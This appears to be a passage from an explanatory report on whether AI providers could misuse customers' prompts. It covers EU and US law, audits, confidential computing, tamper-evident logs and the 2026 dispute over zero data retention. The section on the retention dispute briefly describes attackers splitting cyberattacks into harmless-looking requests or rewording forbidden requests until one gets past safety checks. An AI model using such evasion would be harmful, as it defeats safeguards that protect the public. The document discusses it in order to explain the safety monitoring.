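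Dinneen and Vagle doubt that EU law would help much in practice, because cases take years and often end in voluntary promises that companies keep only in part. The Amazon case took more than three years to produce such promises. The European Commission can move faster when it thinks the damage will be hard to undo. After Meta stopped other AI companies from offering their chatbots through WhatsApp, the Commission sent its objections in February 2026, about two months after it opened the case. It sent a second set in April, again with a view to temporary measures, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Those objections concern the exclusion of rivals, which the Commission could see from Meta's published policy, whereas finding out how a product team had used private prompts would take longer.

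### Google and the publishers

The main open cases about data obtained through market power concern published articles. On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an Article 102 investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles in its AI answers without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Google Search. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) lists the investigation among the Commission's current work on AI.

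The investigation also covers YouTube. Creators have to let Google use the videos they upload, including to train AI, while YouTube's terms stop rival developers from using the same videos. The complaints are that Google exploits creators and excludes rival developers.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for Google's conduct without first proving an abuse, because in October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, where Google handles more than 90% of British searches. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their articles out of Google's AI answers, and out of the training of its other AI models, while staying in the search results. The status covers the AI answers that Google shows in search but not the Gemini chatbot, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review.

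These cases are easier to bring than the founders' would be. A publisher can see an AI answer that repeats its article, and nobody seriously doubts that Google dominates search. The founders can't see what happens to their prompts, and they have several chatbots to choose from.

### How would anyone prove dominance?

The EU normally presumes that a company with at least half of a market is dominant. US courts usually look for a larger share before they infer monopoly power. ChatGPT had 64.5% of chatbot visits in January 2026, which is above the EU threshold, but visits to websites aren't sales, and businesses that buy models through an API may be in a separate market. Besanson counts three major API providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

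Regulators often define a market by asking whether a company could profitably worsen its offer a little. Suppose a provider makes $8 a month in profit from each subscriber, and new terms let it use subscribers' data in ways that add $1 to that. It then makes $9 from each subscriber who stays, so the change is profitable if fewer than about 11% leave. If only 3% leave, the provider seems to have market power.

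This reasoning works badly for hidden uses of data. Customers who don't know what a provider does with their prompts won't leave over it, however many good alternatives they have. Anyone applying the test could mistake their ignorance for a lack of competition. A provider that uses prompts secretly doesn't need market power, so a law that applies only to dominant companies may not cover it.

A provider that openly demands data needs market power, and it would be in a weak position if its customers could easily leave. Dinneen and Vagle accept that providers may be unable to coerce anyone if several stay at the frontier or open-weight models come close to it. Judges also want current evidence of market power. In November 2025, a judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had a monopoly in social networking, because Meta by then faced strong competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC had sued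 five years earlier but had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly.

Some customers depend on one provider even in a competitive market. Besanson points to firms that have built a product around the features of a particular model. US law has a narrow doctrine for locked-in customers. In 1992 the Supreme Court accepted that Kodak might have market power over people who already owned its copiers and needed its parts, even if it faced competition for new buyers. Later courts have mostly confined the doctrine to customers who couldn't have known the terms in advance. A provider whose contract lets it change the terms at any time would reply that its customers had been warned. German law goes further and also protects firms that depend on a supplier because they lack sufficient alternatives, whether or not the supplier dominates its market.

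### Rules that ban the use of customers' data

Legislators can avoid these arguments by banning the conduct directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Data Act do this, as does an older US law on telephone companies. Running a chatbot does not currently bring OpenAI, Anthropic or Google under any of these laws.

| Rule | Who is bound | Can the customer's consent lift the ban? | Aggregated data | How a breach might come to light |
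|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, Article 6(2) | Gatekeepers, for their designated services | The text has no such exception | Covered | European Commission inquiries; complaints; whistleblowers |
| Data Act, Article 4(13) | Companies that hold data from connected products | Not for uses that could undermine the customer's commercial position | Not mentioned | Complaints to national authorities; lawsuits |
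| 47 U.S.C. 222 | US telephone carriers | Yes | Mostly exempt | Carriers' own records; complaints |

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated under the Act. Article 6(2) forbids a gatekeeper to use non-public data that businesses or their customers generate on its service to compete with those businesses. The ban extends to anything the gatekeeper can infer from their commercial activity, such as clicks and searches. If it applied to the founders' provider, it would cover a summary of their prompts and a count of their customers' requests. The founders wouldn't have to show that their method was secret, or that the provider's use of it had harmed competition.

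The EU adopted this ban as part of the DMA in September 2022, before the Commission accepted Amazon's similarly worded promise about sellers' data that December. Dinneen and Vagle reverse this order when they describe the ban as putting Amazon's promise into law.

Gatekeepers must show that they comply. The European Commission reports that they typically restrict access to the data, train staff and audit data flows. One gatekeeper's lawyers check a random sample of requests for data every week. The Commission also says it has evidence that its scrutiny has stopped gatekeepers from doing things they would otherwise have done, but it doesn't describe that evidence. By April 2026 it had opened seven formal investigations into possible breaches of the DMA, none of which concerned Article 6(2). Either gatekeepers are obeying the ban or breaches are hard to find, and outsiders can't easily tell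 which. Some of the companies the Commission consulted feared retaliation if a gatekeeper learned that they had spoken to the Commission.

### Could the DMA reach a chatbot?

The DMA covers only ten types of service, including search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models and chatbots aren't on the list. ICLE, a free-market research centre in the US, concludes that a company can't become a gatekeeper for an AI service unless the service fits one of the existing types. It adds that scholars disagree about whether the European Commission can interpret those types broadly enough to include AI or the EU would have to change the law.

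The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, based on them, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". A chatbot that books a repair visit through another company's app seems to qualify, but one that only answers questions may not.

ChatGPT might also count as a search engine. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law about risks such as illegal content. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts its search users in the EU at 159.1 million, more than three times the DMA's threshold of 45 million. A company must also have a large European turnover or be worth at least €75 billion. By Sofi's figures, Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was valued at about $135 billion, which implies that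 OpenAI is worth about $500 billion, well above that threshold. But the DMA presumes a lasting position only after three financial years above the user thresholds, and OpenAI introduced its full search feature in late 2024. The Commission could act sooner if it investigated and found that ChatGPT was already an important gateway for businesses.

Even then, Article 6(2) might not protect the founders. It covers "business users", who use a service to provide goods or services to its end users. For a search engine, these are mainly the businesses whose websites appear in the results. If the founders built their tool on a designated AI service, they would have a good claim to be business users, because repair firms would be using that service through the tool. If they only used a chatbot to work out their method, they would probably count as end users.

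In its April 2026 review, the European Commission decided not to propose changes to the DMA. It will consider whether some AI services are virtual assistants, and whether it needs to update any of the duties for AI. Many of those it consulted wanted AI added to the list of services the DMA covers. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers, urged caution because they thought competition in AI was already strong.

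The DMA also makes gatekeepers ask users before combining personal data from different services, and the Commission is discussing with them how this applies to training AI. According to the review, more than 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% do on some consent screens. If chatbot users felt the same way, requiring providers to ask would lead many who now share their conversations by default to decline.

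### The clouds under the chatbots

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission extended the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to cloud computing, giving Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure six months to comply (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Many businesses use AI models through these clouds. Sofi reports that Azure's catalogue offers more than 11,000 models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If that catalogue counts as part of Azure or as a service provided with it, Microsoft will not be allowed to use the founders' requests to compete with them. The ban would not apply to the company that made the model.

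The designation may do more for the AI providers themselves. In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the AI developers that others couldn't get, and could make it harder for the developers to change clouds. The staff didn't accuse anyone of misusing the information. But the report shows that OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed to their suppliers much as the founders are exposed to OpenAI and Anthropic, although the two companies have better lawyers and more bargaining power than the founders do.

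From June 2027, Article 6(2) should stop Amazon and Microsoft from using such information to compete with the AI companies that serve customers through their clouds, but it does not stop those AI companies from using the founders' information to compete with the founders.

### Connected machines and imposed terms

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, deals mainly with data from connected products, such as cars and industrial machines. The company that holds the data may not use it to work out a customer's finances or production methods, or to learn anything else that could undermine the customer's position in its own market. For example, a van manufacturer may not study a repair firm's journeys to launch a rival repair service. A chatbot on a website isn't a connected product, but the Act covers virtual assistants when they interact with a connected product. If a repair firm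 asked an assistant to read fault codes from a connected boiler, the ban would probably cover the data.

Article 13 of the Data Act may be more useful to the founders because it isn't limited to connected products. If one business imposes an unfair term about data on another, the term doesn't bind the other business. The Act presumes a term is unfair if it lets a company use the other side's data in a way that significantly harms that side's legitimate interests, especially if the data is commercially sensitive. Anyone acting for business purposes can rely on this, so having individual subscriptions need not exclude the founders, though it probably would under the EU's consumer rules.

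But a business "imposes" a term only if the other side tried to negotiate it and failed. The founders clicked "accept" without trying to negotiate. Even an unanswered email asking the provider to remove the clause might have helped them later. How the article applies to a chatbot's terms is untested.

The Data Act also requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, forbids them to charge for transferring the data out, as Sofi explains. This makes a dissatisfied customer's threat to leave more credible, though leaving doesn't erase what the old supplier has learned.

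### What telephone companies may not do

Telephone companies learn whom their customers call and how often. Section 222 of the US Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, generally lets a carrier use that information only to provide the service it came from, unless the customer agrees to other uses. Carriers may use totals that identify nobody for other purposes, but local carriers that do so must offer the same totals to others on fair terms. Applied to AI, that rule would let a provider count how many firms ask about rescheduling if it was willing to sell the count to the founders and their rivals.

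Dinneen and Vagle suggest a similar duty for AI providers. The existing duty can't simply be extended to them, because it applies to companies that carry messages unchanged, whereas a chatbot writes new text in reply.

The section also protects rival carriers. When a Verizon customer switched to a cable company's phone service, the cable company had to notify Verizon so the customer could keep their number. Verizon used these notices to offer departing customers discounts and gift cards if they stayed. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission ordered it to stop, and a federal appeals court upheld the order the next year. Verizon broke the rule even though its offers saved some customers money, and the cable companies didn't have to prove it had a monopoly.

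They could also tell what was happening, because the offers arrived in the few days between the notice and the transfer. A provider that used the founders' prompts to plan a product might not launch it until two years later, when the founders couldn't tell from the timing that it had used their prompts.

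## Which rules and technical measures let outsiders check a provider?

A ban on using customers' data won't help the founders if their provider can break it without anyone noticing. Some tools, such as hardware that stops a provider's staff from reading prompts, prevent the provider from using the data at all. Others help outsiders detect a breach, help a customer prove one in court, or make a breach unprofitable. A tool can do one of these jobs well and be useless for the others. An accurate list of training data, for instance, doesn't stop anyone from reading the founders' chats.

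### What training data summaries reveal

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. For models that were already on the market, they have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Providers fill in whether they trained the model on people's interactions with it, such as their prompts, and whether they used data from their other products. They mostly answer yes or no and add a general description. They don't have to say how many conversations they used or whether those came from personal or business accounts.

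A "no" in the template would be more useful to a suspicious user than a "yes". It would apply to a named model and all of its training, whereas Anthropic's denial in the enzyme dispute left unclear which model and data the company meant. A false "no" would also be risky, because the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. They must name the sources or owners, say whether the data includes personal information, and state when they collected and first used it. The law doesn't specifically require them to say whether the data includes chats. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the disclosures would give away trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case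 continued.

Companies also describe their training data in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, but these descriptions can be too general to reveal much. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same year, lists data from users who "opted in" to training, without specifying whether that includes people who left a switch in its default position. The founders would learn from either card that chats like theirs can go into training, which they could already have learned from the terms of service.

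These documents cover only the use of data for training. If a product manager reads the founders' chats, or an analyst counts requests for scheduling help, the provider's summary can omit this and still be complete and accurate.

### Audits, internal barriers and whistleblowers

Dinneen and Vagle want outside auditors to check what providers train on. Auditors already examine some of what providers do. OpenAI lists international certifications for how it manages security and privacy in its API and its Enterprise and Edu plans, and another for how it manages AI in its consumer and business products. These certifications show that an outsider examined the company's procedures, but not that the company kept a particular firm's conversations out of training.

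An audit could test that more directly. Suppose an auditor opens 1,000 accounts. In each, the auditor turns training off and has a conversation containing a distinctive but ordinary-looking sentence, then searches the provider's next training dataset for these sentences. If the provider wrongly included 1% of opted-out conversations, the chance of finding none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This is much more reliable than testing a finished model from outside, because the auditor searches the data itself. But it would detect only widespread failures, and would almost certainly miss an employee who looked up one promising firm.

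Internal barriers address that risk. Banks have long needed them because staff who advise on a merger know things that colleagues who trade shares must not use. Software companies have a stricter version called a clean room, in which the people who write a new program have never had access to the original. An AI provider could keep its product teams away from customers' conversations and record where each product idea came from. This would also let an honest provider show that it had developed its planning tool independently.

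Such a barrier can fail, as it did when Amazon's managers got sellers' data through analysts' reports. A provider would therefore have to control access to summaries as well as raw chats, and log every request for either.

Sometimes only an employee will know about a breach. EU law protects workers who report violations of data protection, consumer or competition law, and since August 2026 it has also protected those who report breaches of the AI Act. California passed a law in 2025 that protects certain staff at AI developers, but it mainly concerns catastrophic risks, which don't include the copying of a scheduling tool. Employees in California have broader protection if they report violations of the law to an authority. US trade secret law also lets people disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or official to report a suspected violation. An employee who simply told the founders that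 the provider had broken its contract would be much less certain of protection.

### Who has to prove what

Several laws and proposals would help people who can't get evidence from a technology company. Some require the company to hand over records. Others use a rebuttable presumption, under which a court treats a fact as true unless the other side disproves it.

| Measure and status | What the claimant must show | What happens next | What it covers |
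|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive; for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | The court can order the company to disclose evidence; if it refuses, the court presumes a defect | Injury, and damage to private property or data |
| French bill; passed by the Senate in April 2026 and sent to the National Assembly | An indication that makes use of the work plausible | The provider must show that it didn't use the work | Copyright and related rights |
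| European Parliament resolution, March 2026; not binding | That the provider hasn't met its transparency duties | The provider must show that it didn't use the work | Copyright and related rights |
| TRAIN Act; a US bill that senators reintroduced in July 2025 | A good-faith belief that a developer trained on the claimant's work | The claimant can subpoena training records; refusal creates a presumption of copying | Copyright |

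None of them protects the scheduling method itself. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a firm that loses its lead over competitors. It covers physical and psychological injury and treats software as a product, so it would be more relevant to a case like the Connecticut deaths if that case had arisen in Europe after the new rules applied.

The copyright proposals come closer because they would cover the founders' own explanations and code. Under the TRAIN Act, the founders might be able to find out whether a provider had trained on that text. But like planted markers, this wouldn't show that the provider had used their method in a product.

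A legislature could extend the presumption to ideas. Anyone who had described an unpublished method to a provider could then make the provider explain how it developed a similar product. But most of these claims could be wrong. In the earlier calculation, there was only a 32% chance that a provider with a matching product had used the founders' idea, so a presumption based on access and resemblance would initially be wrong in about two cases out of three. People could also type thousands of vague business ideas into a chatbot and make a claim when the provider launched something similar.

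The rule would be fairer if it required more specific evidence, such as a matching arbitrary detail or a log of product staff opening the conversation. The provider could then answer with its development records. It would have a strong reason to keep good ones, because without them it might lose a case even if it had done nothing wrong.

### Better terms and larger damages

A provider knows which customers have negotiated strong protection for their data, but its other customers don't. Dinneen and Vagle propose a safe harbour that would let firms show one another the data terms they had negotiated without risking an antitrust claim. They model it on a 1984 US law that eased antitrust rules for joint research. They say AI companies have tended to offer customers better protection once other customers' terms became known.

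The proposal would cost little and leave providers free to refuse. But it would have to override any confidentiality clauses in the contracts, and firms would have to exchange only data terms, because competitors who also shared prices might start to fix them. The founders accepted standard terms and had nothing to negotiate, so they would benefit only indirectly, if a trade association used the information to ask for better terms for small firms.

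Dinneen and Vagle also suggest statutory damages, which are set by law and can be collected without proving the size of the loss. Suppose a provider expects to earn $1 million by using the founders' method, and the founders have a 5% chance of proving that it did. The provider would gain on average from breaking its promise unless it had to pay at least $20 million when caught. If better records raised the chance of proof to 50%, $2 million would be enough. The law would also have to override the liability cap in OpenAI's consumer terms.

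Large fixed awards can punish accidents too harshly. If an error in a settings page added a million opted-out accounts to a training set, an award of $100 per account would cost the provider $100 million, even if no user had lost anything. A legislature could reserve the higher amounts for providers that deliberately use a customer's data against that customer's commercial interests.

### How confidential computing works

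Encryption normally protects data while it travels and while it sits in storage, but a server has to decrypt a prompt before a model can process it. At that point, the company that runs the server can usually read it. Confidential computing closes this gap by processing the prompt inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the server's administrators can't look into. It works roughly like this:

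1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for it with a certificate.
2. The provider loads the model and its software into protected memory, which the chip encrypts.
3. The chip computes a hash of that software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It signs a report containing the hash and a new public key whose private half never leaves the protected memory.
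4. The user's device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It then compares the hash with a public list of software versions that outsiders have been able to inspect. These checks are called remote attestation.
5. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that protected environment can decrypt it.
6. The model answers inside the environment, which encrypts the reply and erases the prompt.

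If the founders used such a service, the provider's staff couldn't read their method, and its training pipeline couldn't collect it. Preventing misuse is better than proving it afterwards. But attestation shows only which software is running, so the chip would also certify software that copies prompts into a log. Someone independent has to read the code, and it has to be read again after every update. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on running language models this way, describes Google's privacy assurances as difficult to verify, although Google's system also uses protected hardware.

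In October 2025, academic researchers published a physical attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded traffic between a processor and its memory and extracted keys that let them forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals lack but the server's owner has. Users are better protected when the model's maker and the data centre's owner are separate companies, because the two would have to cooperate to cheat.

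Protected hardware also doesn't hide who sends a request or when, so a provider could still track a firm's growth from its traffic. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published an announcement of the OpenPCC standard (not the same as the paper), which is also meant to keep users anonymous, because payment records and the timing of requests can reveal who they are.

In 2024, researchers found that the protection slowed typical language model requests only modestly, by less than 7%, on one of Nvidia's main AI chips. The main alternative, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, so users don't have to trust the hardware. *OpenPcc* reports that one such system produces about 0.2 tokens a second. At that speed, a 600-token answer would take 50 minutes.

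Apple has used protected servers for some AI requests since 2024, and Meta built a similar system for WhatsApp. OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference, which applies the technique to its own models. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only a small group of business customers have it and that there is no date for a general release. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI hasn't announced a price either.

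### Records that nobody can quietly change

OpenAI says that it logs access to users' content, and Anthropic offers eligible organisations logs of access to their data. A log is weak evidence if the provider can edit it before anyone asks to see it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each entry gets a hash computed from the new record and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, such as "employee 512 opened conversation 88 on 3 March", and *H* is the function that produces the fingerprint. If the provider deletes that record, every hash from that point on changes. The provider can publish the latest hash each day without revealing anything in the log. It then can't rewrite earlier entries without contradicting what it published.

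If the provider used a tree of hashes instead of a chain, it could show the founders their own entries without showing them anyone else's. For a log with a billion entries, proving that one entry belongs to it takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent security certificates, so the method works at scale and costs little.

Even a perfectly preserved log omits events that nobody recorded, such as an engineer copying the chats through an unmonitored system. The provider could also show different versions of the log to different people, unless independent parties compared the hashes they received.

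Similar methods could show what a model was trained on. Before training, the provider publishes a hash of its dataset. During training, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals. An auditor then picks some of those intervals at random, repeats the training for each one, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 100 of them. If the provider secretly used other data in 5% of the intervals, the auditor would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing them all. Repeating 1% of a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million, plus the cost of storing the copies.

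The founders' chats might fill only one interval, and the auditor would then have a 99% chance of missing them. Rerunning the training also never reproduces the original result exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently. The auditor therefore has to permit some error, and researchers have found ways to hide false records within it. The auditor also needs to see the data and the model, which providers guard closely.

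A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that last problem, since it can show a calculation was correct without revealing the data. But it is far too slow for large models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Commercial language models are many thousands of times larger, and training one takes many steps.

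Even a perfect proof would concern exact data, so it would miss the founders' rule if an annotator had reworded it.

### The dispute over zero data retention

Until 2026, business customers who wanted a provider to keep as little of their data as possible could ask for zero data retention. Anthropic then made an exception for its strongest models. From 9 June, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required customers using them to let it keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even if their contracts promised zero retention. Those customers had to accept this or use older models. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

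Anthropic's reason was safety. An attacker can split a cyberattack into many harmless-looking requests, or reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version works. Software that checks each request and immediately discards it can't detect the pattern. In a risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the decision "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It added that the rule could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt it too.

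Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with puzzles, because it would have had to expose its private test questions.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, but the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that used OpenAI's storage, with encryption keys that the customer holds. If the software finds a possible threat, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but not the content. The customer can investigate and choose whether to share more. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review and must report by law.

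OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less than the announcements suggested, since both store data for safety. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, says OpenAI's system encrypts flagged and sampled conversations and places them in the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some data. He thinks Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alerts and leave the case material with the customer.

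Anthropic moved in the same direction. The day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys if they wish, and sends warnings directly to the customer. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, and doesn't charge for it, though customers pay their cloud company for storage. Anthropic repeated that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor until the system was ready.

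OpenAI began rolling out its system in phases on 22 September. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

Both companies still control the terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still makes 30-day retention the default for its strongest models, including Fable 5.2, and says Anthropic may withdraw the temporary zero-retention option. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. In some of those cases, it keeps encrypted records that staff normally can't review. In others, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read conversations that its software flags.

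The safety software still has to read the prompts, wherever they are stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguished "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it" and noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. A customer would want to know that the software reports only a category and a severity, and not, for example, a summary of the customer's plans. Attestation could help confirm this, but only if an outsider could inspect the software. A provider has good reason not to publish its detection rules, because attackers would use them to avoid detection, but an auditor bound to secrecy could inspect them. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on these systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

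Large customers won better terms from Anthropic within about three months, partly because they could see the rule they objected to. Individual users gained nothing, and that includes the founders if they still pay for individual subscriptions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

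### Deleting data or keeping evidence

A provider can't later train on a conversation it never stored, and a thief or a court can't get it from the provider either. But if the founders suspect that someone used their method during the few minutes the provider had it, there will be nothing to search. Longer storage preserves evidence but leaves more time for misuse. Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer.

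The founders already have the content, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. They lack proof that the provider received it and a record of what happened next. A provider could supply the proof with a signed receipt. The founders' software would combine the conversation with a long random number, compute a hash, and send the hash to the provider. The provider would check the hash, add the date, sign it and delete the text. In a dispute, the founders could reveal the conversation and the random number, and anyone could recompute the hash. The random number prevents other people from guessing a short prompt and testing whether it matches the hash.

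The provider would separately keep a tamper-evident log of who opened the conversation, which datasets received it and when the system deleted it. The log would contain almost none of the founders' method, and it would provide the traceability Cao asks for while still letting the provider delete the conversation early.

Customers who store the conversations themselves become responsible for securing up to 30 days of sensitive records, which their own opponents in court may request. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company had explained whether someone suing the AI provider could obtain logs on a customer's servers. If a court ordered a provider to preserve everything, as happened to OpenAI in 2025, customers' storage settings might no longer determine which records were kept.

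### A sealed mode for consumers

The systems in the August dispute are for businesses. For consumers, Christakis proposes Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for health, mental health and other very sensitive subjects. By default, the provider wouldn't train on these conversations or use them for ads, would delete them quickly, and would let staff read them only in defined exceptions. It would keep any memory of the user separate from the rest of the chatbot and let the user see and delete it. It would also record staff access in logs that nobody can alter, and have outsiders review the logs periodically.

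The temporary chats that providers already offer mostly affect whether the user can find a conversation again. Sealed Mode would limit what the provider can do with the conversation. It would also let a person with a long illness continue an earlier conversation, so they wouldn't have to choose between privacy and useful advice.

The proposal is sound, but it depends on how the provider implements it. The provider could later change a promise not to train on sealed chats, as Anthropic changed its default in 2025. Confidential computing would make the promise much harder to break. Christakis cites Apple's and Meta's systems as evidence that this is feasible, and considers some form of independent verification essential. The options range from a company's own declaration, through technical certification, to a seal supervised by data protection authorities. The first would add little to the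 privacy policies that people already have to take on trust.

People also don't keep each conversation to one topic. Someone may begin by asking for a recipe and end by describing an eating disorder, and by then the conversation is in the wrong mode. The chatbot could offer to move it, but it would have to read and classify the conversation to know when to do so. A provider would also lose some of its most valuable advertising data, so it may not offer such a mode unless a law requires it or enough people choose a chatbot for it. The exceptions for safety would raise the same questions as Anthropic's 30-day rule, and these users have much less bargaining power than a bank.

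Sealed Mode as proposed is for health problems, so it wouldn't cover the founders' scheduling method. It could easily be extended to unpublished research and inventions. Some users would need that extension for only a few conversations, so a provider might accept losing the training data.

### What the founders could use

The founders have the best options before they type the method. They could run an open-weight model on their own computer, or use an API under business terms. OpenAI offers zero retention only to approved customers who accept further requirements, and Private Inference is only a small pilot. The founders can also save dated copies of their work and choose a few arbitrary details at random, such as the 17-minute overrun.

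If a user has already explained a method in a consumer chat, none of the technical measures can undo the disclosure. The user could still reduce further use of the chat by saving a copy, turning off training and then deleting it.

Suppose two years later the provider launches a planning tool that uses the same rule. A training data summary might confirm that the model learned from consumer chats, which the founders already assumed. An audit might show that the provider generally respects opt-outs, but not whether someone on the product team read their conversation. The founders would learn far more from the access log, which records who opened the conversation.

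In this example, the chance that the provider used the idea is 32% after a match. A reliable log would show product staff opening the chats in 80% of cases where the provider had used the idea and in 5% of cases where it hadn't. These figures are invented too. If the log showed such access, the probability would rise to about 88%. If it showed none, the probability would fall to about 9%, and the founders could reasonably drop the matter without paying a lawyer.

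A log of staff access to chats would be useful to founders whatever it showed, and the provider could easily share it with them. A founder in the EU can ask when and why staff opened a chat, but a founder on an individual plan in the United States would probably have to sue to find out.
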